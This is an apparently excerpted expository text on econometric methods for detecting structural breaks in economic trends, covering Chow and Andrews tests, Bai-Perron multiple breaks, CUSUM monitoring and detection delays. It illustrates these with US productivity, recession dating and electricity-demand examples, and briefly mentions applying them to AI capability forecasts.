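The parameters for price and wage setting changed a great deal along with inflation. Firms chose new prices more often as inflation rose in the late 1960s and 1970s, and less often as it fell in the 1980s and 1990s. This makes sense, since an outdated price costs a firm more when other prices are rising quickly. But then the fraction of firms choosing a new price each quarter, which Calvo pricing treats as fixed, partly reflects firms' decisions. If those decisions depend on inflation, they also depend on monetary policy, and Lucas's objection applies to the model meant to answer it. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez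 suggested models in which firms decide when to change prices, though these are harder to solve.

Schorfheide (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, found a similar pattern with a simpler method. He fitted one DSGE model to three periods separately, with parameters fixed within each period. The average waits below follow from his estimates of the share of firms unable to choose a new price.

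| Period | Estimated inflation target, % a year | Firms unable to choose a new price each quarter | Average wait, quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–1969 | 3.8 | 78% | 4.5 |
| 1970–1979 | 6.1 | 57% | 2.3 |
| 1987–2004 | 3.3 | 79% | 4.8 |

To see whether the change would matter to a central bank, he then simulated a quarter-point cut in interest rates and compared how much inflation rose with how much output rose. The 90% ranges for this trade-off in the 1960s and the 1970s both overlapped with the range for the latest period. Many other estimates had moved along with the pricing parameter, and their combined effect on the trade-off was too small to detect. The overlap shows that a large change in one parameter need not greatly change the policy advice drawn from a model, though it doesn't prove that the trade-off stayed the same.

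In another *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, Cogley (2008) doubted that the pricing parameters had moved at all. Whenever Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez let a pricing parameter drift, they held the policy rule fixed. If policy had changed instead, the pricing parameter might have drifted to make up for it. Letting all the parameters drift together would have been better, but Cogley accepted that the computing methods of the time could not handle it.

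He also had evidence from his own work with Argia Sbordone, in which they let the trend in inflation drift but kept the pricing parameters fixed. Their model's forecasts of inflation relative to trend had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a statistical model without its restrictions. Their model also implied that prices typically last 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months that other researchers had found in records of individual prices. This second match is especially useful because the price records weren't used to estimate the model. Cogley and Sbordone also let the pricing parameters vary, and found no compelling evidence that these had changed.

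Inoue and Rossi (2007) developed a procedure for finding which of a model's parameters are stable and applied it to the Great Moderation, the period of calmer output and inflation that began in the mid-1980s. They found instability mainly in the central bank's policy rule and in the equations for how households spread spending over time and how output responds to interest rates. Household tastes enter the model through the spending equation, so its parameters should have been among the least affected by changes in policy.

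Researchers agree fairly well that something changed in these models, but much less on which parameters changed. If a model omits a source of change or holds it fixed, the parameters allowed to vary may absorb its effects.

### What makes a parameter structural

Cogley points out that Lucas said the old models were not structural, but did not say that DSGE models were. If a model were exactly right, its estimates of tastes and technology would be the same before and after a policy change, given enough data. If it is only an approximation, the estimates converge to whatever values fit the data best. A new policy changes the data, so it may change the estimates of tastes and technology as well as the parameters of the policy rule.

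Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez show how this can happen with an invented economy where people live for two periods, working when young and living off their savings when old. An economist fits a model with a single household that lives forever and estimates how patient it is. Everyone's true patience is constant, but the estimate changes with the relative sizes of the two generations, so a baby boom would look like a change in patience.

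Schorfheide found a possible real case in US data from 1949 to 2003. He used wages, hours, spending and taxes to calculate a parameter for how people weigh spending against leisure, which models often treat as a matter of taste, unaffected by policy. When the tax rate on labour income rose by 1%, the parameter rose by about 1%. One explanation is that the parameter reflects something the model leaves out, such as work people do at home or the difficulty of finding a job.

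Parameters that describe technology may be no more stable than those that describe preferences. Most DSGE models hold constant the parameter for how much output rises when firms add capital. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez find this hard to believe when firms develop technology on purpose. If labour becomes expensive relative to capital, firms have a reason to invent methods that use less labour, which may change the parameter.

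The economist Leonid Hurwicz wrote in 1962 that "the concept of structure is relative to the domain of modifications anticipated". A parameter may stay constant through a small change in interest rates but not through a lasting change in inflation. Putting a mechanism into a model helps an economist reason about those changes, but doesn't by itself make the parameters invariant. Showing that they are invariant requires separate evidence, whether the model describes inflation or AI research.

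## How a break is found after the fact

An economist looking for a break in past data has to decide whether a trend changed and, if so, when. The standard tests date from 1960 onwards, and each new one removed an assumption the previous one needed.

### The Chow test

Gregory Chow's test of 1960 assumes that the economist knows the date of the possible break in advance. The economist first fits one equation to all the data and adds up the squared errors, which gives SSE₀. The next step is to split the data at the chosen date, fit the same equation to each part separately and add up the squared errors again, which gives SSE₁. Two separate fits can never do worse than one, so the improvement has to be larger than chance would produce. The test statistic is

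F = [(SSE₀ − SSE₁)/k] / [SSE₁/(n − 2k)]

where n is the number of observations and k is the number of parameters in one fit. If nothing changed, F is usually near 1 or below it.

The second column below shows the growth of an invented quantity in doublings a year. A change in the slope of a log-linear trend appears as a change in average yearly growth. That average is the only parameter, so k = 1.

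| Year | Growth | F for a break after this year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | – |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 11 | 1.5 | – |
| 12 | 1.5 | – |

Suppose a new production method arrived at the end of year 6, and the forecaster chose that date to test before seeing any of the growth figures. Growth averages 1.0 up to then and 1.4 afterwards. The squared errors add up to 1.16 around the overall average of 1.2, and to 0.28 + 0.40 = 0.68 around the two separate averages. So F = 0.48 / (0.68/10) = 7.06. With twelve observations and no break, F would exceed 4.96 only 5% of the time, so the forecaster concludes that growth changed.

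### Searching for the date

Usually nobody knows the date of a break in advance. Running a Chow test at the year where the line on a chart seems to bend can mislead, because random noise also produces apparent bends, and choosing the most convincing one almost guarantees a large F statistic.

Choosing a break date based on a historical event can still mean choosing it based on the data. Hansen (1992) uses the oil shock of 1974 as an example. Economists "know" that it slowed growth because they saw growth slow afterwards. If they chose 1974 because of the slowdown, they can't use the standard Chow test to show that something changed then.

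In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed computing F for every possible break date and taking the largest value. In the example, the largest is again 7.06, for a break after year 6. But the largest of nine F values tends to be higher than one chosen beforehand, so a cutoff of 4.96 is too low. Economists made little use of Quandt's test for three decades because nobody had worked out the correct cutoff.

Donald Andrews published the cutoffs in 1993 and recalculated them with ten times as many simulations in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (2003). These are his values for one parameter in a long series, next to the ordinary cutoffs for a break date fixed in advance.

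| False alarm rate | Date fixed in advance | Search over the middle 70% of the data | Search over the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.71 | 7.12 | 8.13 |
| 5% | 3.84 | 8.68 | 9.71 |
| 1% | 6.63 | 12.16 | 13.17 |

Searches skip candidate break dates near either end of the data, a practice called trimming, because a split there would leave one regime with too few observations for reliable estimates. They usually exclude 15% at each end. In the example, this leaves the nine dates for which the table shows an F.

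An F of 7.06 is well below 8.68. The same twelve numbers therefore count as a break if the forecaster knew the date beforehand, but not if they found it by searching. Andrews's cutoffs are only a rough guide for a series this short, but ignoring them would be a serious mistake, because even in a long series with no break, the largest F over the middle 70% of the data exceeds the ordinary cutoff of 3.84 about four times in ten.

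### How precisely the data fix the date

The usual estimate of the break date is the one that gives the smallest squared errors, which is also the one with the largest F. Jushan Bai worked out a confidence interval for it in 1997. For a change in an average, it extends on each side of the estimate by

c × σ²/δ²

observations, where δ is the size of the change, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c is 7.7 for a 90% interval or 11.0 for a 95% interval. In the example, δ is 0.4 and σ² is 0.068, so the 95% interval is year 6 plus or minus nearly five years. That is most of the series.

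The number of observations does not appear in the formula, because only those close to the break carry much information about its date. More data help to estimate δ and σ², but another twenty years of growth figures would do little to show whether the change came after year 5 or year 6. If the change were twice as large, the interval would be a quarter as wide.

Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller argued that even Bai's intervals contain the true date too rarely when the break is small or moderate, and they proposed an alternative. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, compares the two methods using US GDP data from 1960 to 2011, looking for one break in the coefficients of a forecasting equation and another in the variance of its errors.

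| | Estimated date | Bai, 90% interval | Elliott and Müller, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | late 1980 | 1979 to 1982 | 1981 to 2011 |
| Variance | 1983 | within 1983 | 1980 to 1993 |

The variance clearly fell, from 14.8 to 4.9, but the two methods give intervals for the date of the change that differ in width by more than a decade. For the coefficients, the second interval runs to the end of the sample and doesn't include the estimated date. Hansen found only weak evidence that the coefficients had changed. Bai's method still produced a three-year interval because it assumes there was a break.

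### More than one break

Quandt's search allows for only one break. If growth rises for some years and then returns to its old rate, the two changes partly cancel in any single split of the data, and the search may find neither.

Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in papers of 1998 and 2003. They choose the set of dates that gives the smallest total squared errors. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 650 monthly observations allow about 45 million ways to place three breaks. But the same data contain only about 211,000 unbroken stretches. Their program calculates the squared errors for each stretch once, finds the best single break for every shorter span of the data, and uses those results to find the best two breaks, then three, and so on. The method also gives a confidence interval for each break date.

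Adding more breaks always improves the fit, so economists need a rule for when to stop. One option is to test the whole series, split it at the estimated break and test each part again, until no part shows a significant break. Another is to choose the number of breaks that gives the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that combines the errors with a penalty for each estimated quantity.

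Different methods for dating a break can give different answers. *Structural Change in (Economic) Time Series* (Kleiber, 2017) compares several of them on more than 60 years of oil prices, and they broadly agree for the part of the series up to the mid-1980s.

### US labour productivity

Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, demonstrated these methods on labour productivity in US durable-goods manufacturing. His data are monthly growth rates of output per hour worked, from March 1947 to April 2001. The model predicts each month's growth from a constant and the previous month's growth, so a break can change two parameters, the constant and the coefficient on the previous month's growth.

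strucchange's *US Labor Productivity*, a help page for a package in the statistics language R, includes Hansen's data and a fresh set of estimates with the same model. The dates below come from that program rather than from his article. Each is the last month of the old regime.

| Breaks allowed | Estimated dates | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −4,221 |
| 1 | December 1981 | −4,220 |
| 2 | July 1965, April 1991 | −4,213 |
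| 3 | August 1956, November 1965, April 1991 | −4,207 |
| 4 | August 1956, July 1965, December 1981, May 1991 | −4,194 |
| 5 | August 1956, July 1965, September 1973, December 1981, May 1991 | −4,176 |

Whether there was a break depends on the method. Allowing for one break lowers the sum of squared errors from 0.05586 to 0.05431, which gives an F of about 9.2. Andrews's cutoffs apply to F multiplied by the number of parameters tested, here two, which gives 18.4. This exceeds his 1% cutoff for two parameters, 15.56, so by this test there was a break.

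The BIC narrowly favours no break. Adding one break improves the part of the score that measures fit by 18.3 points. But it also adds three quantities to estimate (a second constant, a second coefficient and the date), each with a penalty of log 650, or about 6.5 points, for a total of 19.4. The two methods disagree because the BIC has a higher threshold for accepting a break. The F calculation also assumes that the noise was equally large throughout, which is doubtful for US data that span the Great Moderation.

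The date of the break is even less certain. Bai's formula applied to these results gives a 90% interval from late 1976 to early 1987. A search for one break puts it in 1981, while a search for two puts them in 1965 and 1991. If the series had two clear breaks, the search for one should have found one of them. The fits probably reflect several small changes, or a gradual one, rather than one or two sharp breaks.

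Economists often date a productivity slowdown to about 1973, but that year appears in the table only when the program is set to find five breaks. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, reports a single break, most likely in the early 1970s, when productivity growth fell from roughly 0.6% to 0.3% a quarter. This estimate covers the whole economy rather than durable-goods factories, and it comes from a model in which households and firms form beliefs about future productivity. Both results could be right, because the estimated date depends heavily on the data and the model.

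### A broken trend or a wandering one

All these tests assume that the data return to a trend after a shock. If the series is a random walk with drift, in which every shock is permanent, it will stray from any straight line for years at a time. Two lines will often fit it much better than one, even though its average growth never changes.

In 1982, Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 long US economic series for a unit root, the property that makes shocks permanent. They couldn't reject a unit root for most of the series, which suggested that recessions and booms permanently shift the economy's path.

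Perron replied in 1989 that a break in the trend could produce the same result. Suppose output always returns to its trend, but the trend dropped in 1929. A single line fitted to the whole period runs below most of the earlier data and above most of the later data. Output then appears to stay on one side of its trend for years, as a random walk would. Perron allowed for a break at the Great Crash of 1929 or the oil shock of 1973 and rejected the unit root for most of the series. On his account, all but one of the shocks to each of these series were temporary.

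Eric Zivot and Andrews objected in 1992 that Perron had chosen these dates because he knew what had happened to the data. They let the test search for the date and raised the cutoff to account for the search. The evidence against a unit root weakened for many of the series but strengthened for several others.

The dispute is hard to settle because the two accounts differ mainly in how often permanent shocks arrive. A random walk has one every year, while Perron's broken trend has one in the whole sample. A series with a few large permanent shocks falls between the two, and a century of yearly data contains few such shocks.

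A change in slope that looks decisive if values scatter around a line may be unremarkable if they follow a random walk. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of a quarter of a doubling and the forecaster has ten years of data. The standard error of the slope is then about 0.03 doublings a year if values scatter around a line, and about 0.08 if they follow a random walk.

Testing yearly changes, as in the invented example, protects against mistaking a random walk for a broken trend. It also allows the use of Andrews's cutoffs, which don't apply to an equation with a time trend. But the test is weaker if the data really do scatter around a line, because each yearly change then contains the noise of two years, which hides much of the trend.

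### Where the tests go wrong

Short series cause both false alarms and missed breaks. Hansen's GDP equation had seven coefficients and about 200 quarters of data. Andrews's large-sample theory gave a p-value of 0.008 for a break in the coefficients. Hansen then simulated many series without a break, using noise as large as the errors in the real data, and ran the full search on each. The largest statistic was at least as high as the one from the real data in 10.6% of the simulations, so the result was not significant even at the 10% level.

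Hansen's earlier study of US output from 1889 to 1987 shows how a test can miss a change. The estimated effect of one year's growth on the next was −0.12 up to 1929, 0.60 from 1930 to 1947 and 0.05 afterwards. Yet a test that needs no break date did not reject a constant effect. When Hansen simulated data in which the effect varied, a test with a 10% false alarm rate detected the variation 30% of the time. When the size of the noise varied as well, it did so only 11% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate. With about a hundred yearly observations, failing to find a break was weak evidence that there had been none.

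Forecasters often care most about breaks near the end of the data, but trimming excludes them. By default, strucchange requires every regime to contain at least 15% of the observations. In the productivity data, the latest break it could detect was in March 1993, eight years before the end of the sample. Many economists believe that US productivity growth picked up around the mid-1990s, but the program could not have found a break then, however strong the evidence.

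Andrews also devised a test for breaks near the end of a sample, which compares the errors in the last few observations with those in earlier stretches of the same length. But conclusions about recent breaks can easily change. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* reports that conclusions about a slowdown in Canada since 1990 changed considerably from year to year, as statisticians revised the data and new observations arrived. Monitoring a series for breaks as it grows requires different methods.

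Noise that carries over from one period to the next also causes false alarms, even when it falls well short of a random walk. If half of each year's noise carries over, the variance of a long-run average is three times what the usual formula implies. The ordinary F is then about three times too large, so an F of 7 should be read as little more than 2. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare recommend a version of the Chow test that corrects for this. The correction needs an estimate of how much noise carries over, and that estimate is imprecise in a short series.

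A smoothly curving trend, like the earlier ct² example, will also set off a break test. If growth rises steadily from zero to one doubling a year over ten years of quarterly data, with noise of a quarter of a doubling, splitting the series in the middle gives an F of about 37, compared with a cutoff of about 3.3 for a date fixed in advance. The test correctly rejects a single straight line, but that doesn't mean two straight lines are the right replacement.

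When two lines are fitted to a steady curve like this one, the best split is in the middle of the sample, so the estimated break date moves as data are added. It falls near year 5 with ten years of data and near year 6 with twelve. The date of a real break should stay roughly the same. An economist can also fit a smooth curve and compare its BIC with that of the two lines. Both checks are useful for two-line fits to AI capability scores, where a date that keeps moving forward would suggest gradual acceleration rather than a new regime.

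## How long it takes to confirm a break as it happens

A forecaster following a trend as it unfolds must decide after each new figure whether to declare a break or keep watching. Statisticians call this problem sequential monitoring. Declaring breaks too readily causes false alarms, while waiting for certainty lengthens the detection delay, the time between a break and its declaration.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

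Rerunning a standard break test whenever a new figure arrives adds another chance of a false alarm each time. If there were no break, twenty tests at the 5% level on separate data would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Tests on a growing data set overlap, so the risk builds up more slowly. For example, a forecaster who knows the old average might test at the 5% level, after every observation, whether the average of all the data so far differs from it. With normally distributed noise and no break, the chance of a false alarm is about 19% within ten observations and 37% within a hundred.

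Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, warned economists against monitoring for breaks with tests designed for completed data, because such a test will eventually signal a nonexistent break with probability one. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. After n observations, the sum of the noise has a standard deviation of σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one observation. A 5% test signals a break when the sum is more than 1.96 of its standard deviations from zero. The law implies that the sum keeps returning to about √(2 log log n) times its standard deviation. This multiple grows extremely slowly but without limit, so it eventually passes 1.96 or any other fixed cutoff.

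Chu and colleagues proposed two monitoring procedures that limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. In simulations, the procedures' detection delay depended on the size of the change, the amount of noise and how late in the monitoring period the break came.

### Page's CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page had proposed a different solution in 1954, the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM. It detects a rise in average growth as follows.

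1. The forecaster specifies the old average μ, the size of the rise δ and the standard deviation of the noise σ.
2. For each new figure x, they calculate how much more probable it is under the new average than under the old one, and take the logarithm. With normal noise, this log-likelihood ratio is (δ/σ²)(x − μ − δ/2). It is positive if x is closer to the new average.
3. They add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero.
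4. They declare a break when the total reaches a chosen threshold h.

Without the reset, a long stable period would build up a large negative total, which the data after a later break would first have to offset. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that the running total equals the evidence for a break at whichever past date fits the data best. The procedure therefore searches for the break date without rerunning any test.

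The table applies the procedure to the invented growth figures from the earlier Chow test example, where average growth rose after year 6 from 1.0 to 1.4 doublings a year. It uses those averages and a σ of 0.25.

| Year | Growth | Log-likelihood ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −3.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −2.6 | 0 |
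| 6 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | −1.3 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 7.7 |

If the forecaster requires odds of 20 to 1, the threshold is log 20, or 3.0, and the alarm comes in year 7. Requiring 100 to 1 delays the alarm to year 9, and requiring 1,000 to 1 delays it to year 12. These are the odds of a break only for someone who considered a break and no break equally likely beforehand.

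A search for a break in the same twelve figures found none that was significant at the 5% level. The CUSUM seems to do better mainly because the forecaster gave it both averages and the noise level, which nobody would have known in year 7.

### False alarms against delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how well such a rule can perform. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) describe in *Beyond boundaries*, he measured false alarms by the average time until the first one when nothing has changed, and delay by its average under the least favourable break date and the least favourable data before it.

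With a threshold of h, the average time to a false alarm is at least eʰ observations. Lorden also proved that if this average must be at least γ, no rule can have a worst-case delay much shorter than

log γ / I

where I is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the break. The bound applies when γ is large, and the CUSUM reaches it. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, however large or small γ is. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes how Tze Leung Lai extended the theory in 1998 to data in which each observation may depend on earlier ones.

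Because the bound depends on the logarithm of γ, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the threshold. A threshold that is too low can trigger a false alarm well before the break. Xie and colleagues simulated a series whose average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM detected the rise 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112.

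The software company JMP published average waits for a CUSUM with h = 5, designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation. It compared them with the waits for a Shewhart chart, an older quality-control method that raises an alarm when a single observation is far enough from the average.

| Actual shift, standard deviations | Observations until alarm, CUSUM | Observations until alarm, Shewhart |
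|---|---|---|
| None | 465 | 370 |
| 0.25 | 139 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Adding up evidence over several observations helps most when the shift is small compared with the noise, because a single observation is enough to reveal a very large shift.

### Two formulas for the delay

Lorden's bound becomes a practical formula once the forecaster knows how much evidence each observation adds, which depends on the kind of noise.

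Suppose first that the noise sits in the growth rates, as in a random walk with drift. After the break, x exceeds the old average by δ on average, so each observation adds δ²/2σ² to the running total. The total reaches h after about

2hσ²/δ² periods

For JMP's one-standard-deviation shift, this gives a delay of 10 observations, close to the actual 10.4. Halving the shift quadruples the delay. Collecting data more often doesn't help. Quarterly growth at an annual rate has four times the variance of yearly growth, which cancels the benefit of four times as many figures.

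The calculation changes if the values scatter around a stable trend line. When the slope changes by δ, the gap between the new trend and the old line is δt after t years, so later observations carry far more evidence than earlier ones. An observation at time t adds (δt)²/2σ² on average. With n observations a year, the total after T years is approximately

nδ²T³/6σ²

Setting this equal to h gives a delay of

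T = (6hσ²/nδ²)^(1/3) years

In this case, halving the change in slope lengthens the delay by only about 60%, and more frequent data shorten it, provided the noise in each figure is independent. The table gives delays in years for odds of 20 to 1 and noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of a doubling. In the second column, that standard deviation applies to yearly growth.

| Change in slope, doublings a year | Noise in growth rates | Stable line, yearly data | Stable line, monthly data |
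|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 9.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 37 | 4.8 | 2.1 |

For small changes, the type of noise matters more than anything else in the calculation, and the same will be true of AI data. A forecaster who assumes the data vary around a stable trend line, when shocks are permanent, will expect to confirm breaks quickly and will get frequent false alarms.

### A decade or more for US productivity

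A break in US labour productivity growth can take a long time to confirm. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, put trend growth at about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, 1.5% in the 1970s and nearly 3% again in the late 1990s. They note that the standard deviation of yearly growth is about as large as these shifts, roughly 1.5 percentage points. If quarterly shocks are independent, annualised quarterly growth has a standard deviation of about 3 points.

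For a one-point shift and odds of 20 to 1, the growth-rate formula gives 2 × 3.0 × 3² / 1² = 54 quarters, or 13.5 years. The delays below are in years.

| Shift in trend growth | Odds of 10 to 1 | Odds of 20 to 1 | Odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 41 | 54 | 83 |
| 1 point | 10 | 13.5 | 21 |
| 1.5 points | 4.6 | 6.0 | 9.2 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats the old slope, the noise and the size of the shift as known. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the old average from a limited number of years, m. Its error doesn't shrink as data from the new regime accumulate. For a known break date, if D is the idealised delay, the delay becomes

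D / (1 − D/m)

With 25 years of data from the old regime, confirming a 1.5-point shift takes about eight years instead of six, and confirming a one-point shift takes 29 years instead of 13.5. If the old regime lasted less than 13.5 years, the average evidence for a one-point shift never reaches 20 to 1, however long the new regime continues.

Not knowing the size of the shift adds less delay. Lorden's general version of the CUSUM tries a range of sizes and keeps the one that fits best. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that, as false alarms become rarer, its delay approaches the same bound, though it needs a somewhat higher threshold. Noise that carries over from one period to the next adds more delay. If half of it carries over, as in the earlier example, the delay triples.

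### Recognising the productivity shifts

The historical record is consistent with delays of this length. In early 1970, the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, put trend productivity growth at 2.8% a year. It lowered the estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Edge and colleagues conclude that economists recognised the slowdown gradually and took about five years to see its full size.

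The revival of the mid-1990s took similarly long to recognise. In 1997, the economist Alan Blinder still put trend growth at 1.1%. Robert Gordon raised his estimate from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

Edge and colleagues compared such estimates with a simple rule based on the Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a moving trend from noise. Each year, the rule moves the estimated trend 11.5% of the way towards the latest growth figure. After a lasting shift, the estimate takes about six years to get halfway to the new trend. They ran the rule on both the data available at the time and the revised data of February 2004. The table compares the results with Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates. All figures are percentages a year.

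| January of | Published growth for 1996 | CBO's trend estimate | Rule, data of the time | Rule, 2004 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1998 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 1999 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Data revisions mattered. In January 1997, the published figures suggested that growth had slowed, and only later revisions turned 1996 into a strong year. Part of the jump in January 2000 came from a change in how statisticians measured output. But the last column shows that better data would not have confirmed the break early. With the revised figures, the rule's estimate rose by only 0.2 points between 1997 and 2000, because too few years had passed to separate a new trend from a run of good years.

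The rule tracked the published forecasts closely in both decades, so economists don't seem to have been much slower than their data justified. That conclusion depends on 11.5% being a reasonable rate of learning, which is hard to estimate from the data. One study that Edge and colleagues cite estimated the rate with a 90% interval that included zero, and a rate of zero would mean that the trend never moves.

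### Publication lags, revisions and hindsight

Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, separated these sources of delay more formally for labour productivity and multifactor productivity (the output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain). The table shows how much uncertainty about a given year's trend remained as information arrived, measured as the variance of the error as a percentage of its value before any figures for that year were available.

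| Information available | Multifactor productivity | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to the previous year | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with the model's parameters known | 92 | 97 |
| Plus every release for the year itself | 78 | 67 |
| Plus 12 more years of data | 36 | 26 |

Data from later years removed more uncertainty about a given year than all the releases for that year itself. Even after 12 years, the typical error (standard deviation) for labour productivity was about half its original size. Multifactor productivity figures have often appeared years late, but these delays made only a modest difference to the estimates.

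Goto and colleagues also show that an estimate can change in hindsight even when the underlying data barely change. The CBO first estimated trend growth in total factor productivity (another name for multifactor productivity) for 2010 at 1.2%, then raised it to 3.0% in 2021. Official estimates of actual growth in 2010 stayed around 3% throughout, but the CBO came to attribute more of that growth to the trend and less to the business cycle.

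The economist Athanasios Orphanides had drawn attention to data revisions in studies of monetary policy. But in 2002 he and Simon van Norden examined estimates of the US output gap and also found that the estimates later changed mainly because of hindsight. Faster publication and more accurate first estimates would therefore shorten the delay only slightly.

Combining several series may help more. If they share a trend but have partly independent noise, combining them lowers σ², and the delay falls in proportion. In *Following the Trend*, Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella report that a dynamic factor model, which extracts the common movement from a set of series, detects shifts in long-run growth in real time "in a timely and reliable manner". However, they applied the model to a slowdown that had already happened, which is an easier test than monitoring an unknown future.

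### Waiting to be sure

Institutions may also wait on purpose. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, dates US recessions, and it prefers a late announcement to one it might have to withdraw. The table shows how long the committee took to announce recent turning points.

| Recession began | Announced | Recession ended | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
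| July 1990 | 9 months later | March 1991 | 21 months later |
| March 2001 | 8 months later | November 2001 | 20 months later |
| December 2007 | 12 months later | June 2009 | 15 months later |
| February 2020 | 4 months later | April 2020 | 15 months later |

The committee announced the start of the 1990 recession a month after the recession had ended. Its shortest delay was in 2020, when output fell so sharply that a few months of data left little doubt. A recession is easier to confirm than a change in trend growth, because the fall in output is usually large compared with normal noise.

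Prior beliefs can lengthen the delay too. Someone who thinks a break has a 1 in 21 chance starts with odds of 20 to 1 against it, and needs evidence of 400 to 1 to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour. That doubles h, so the idealised delay for a 1.5-point productivity shift rises from six years to twelve. Such scepticism is reasonable if breaks are rare, but two forecasters with the same data can reach the same conclusion years apart.

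Sometimes a break is confirmed late mainly because nobody tests for it. The fall in US output volatility that began the Great Moderation happened around 1984, but Chang-Jin Kim and Charles Nelson established it only in 1999, and Margaret McConnell and Gabriel Perez-Quiros in 2000. If a forecaster had known the two variances from Hansen's GDP equation, 14.8 and 4.9, and run a CUSUM for the change, each quarter after the break would have added about 0.22 to the total on average. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would have taken about three and a half years, and odds of 100 to 1 a little over five. Even if the forecaster had needed to estimate both variances, the test could probably have detected the change well before 1999.

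## How forecasters work when breaks may come

Forecasters have to publish figures long before anyone can confirm a break. They can rarely avoid the first error after a break, but they can choose methods that recover quickly, or build the chance of a break into their forecasts. The right choice depends on which kinds of change do the most damage.

### What makes a forecast fail

In the 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry split the forecast error into parts with different causes. Their approach is easiest to see for a growth rate g that tends to return to a long-run average μ:

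gₜ = μ + ρ(gₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ

Here ρ is the share of any deviation that carries over to the next year, and e is noise. Suppose that μ changes to μ\* and ρ to ρ\* just after a forecaster has predicted next year's growth. Even if the forecaster knew the old parameters exactly, the error will be

(1 − ρ\*)(μ\* − μ) + (ρ\* − ρ)(gₜ − μ) + eₜ₊₁

In practice there are also terms for errors in the estimates of μ and ρ, inaccurate recent figures, and variables the model leaves out.

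Suppose average growth rises from 1.0 to 1.4 doublings a year while ρ stays at 0.3. The forecast will be too low by an average of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 doublings every year until the forecaster changes μ. If ρ rises to 0.6 instead and the average stays at 1.0, the forecast is too low after a year of above-average growth and too high after a year of below-average growth. These errors make the forecasts less accurate but cancel out over time.

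A missing variable by itself also does limited harm. The model fits the past less well, but as long as nothing changes, its forecasts will be about as inaccurate as that fit suggests. Hendry (2000), in *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy*, reached a similar ranking without assuming a particular model. He concluded that shifts in intercepts and trends are a major cause of systematic forecast failure, and that other sources of error seem to matter less. The Economics Observatory website applies this reasoning to official five-year forecasts of UK productivity, which were systematically wrong.

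### US electricity after 1973

For most of the period after the Second World War, US electricity consumption grew by 7% a year while prices fell steadily, according to *Electric Utilities*, a chapter in the collection of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. At that rate, consumption doubles about every ten years. Prices then rose steeply, and growth became uncertain.

The first shortfall came within months of the 1973 oil shock. From December 1973 to June 1974, power generation averaged 7% below forecast. *Staff analysis of electric utility energy savings, December 1973 through June 1974* attributed more than half of the gap to conservation measures, including public appeals and temporary changes in electricity rates. Much of the shortfall could therefore have looked temporary at the time.

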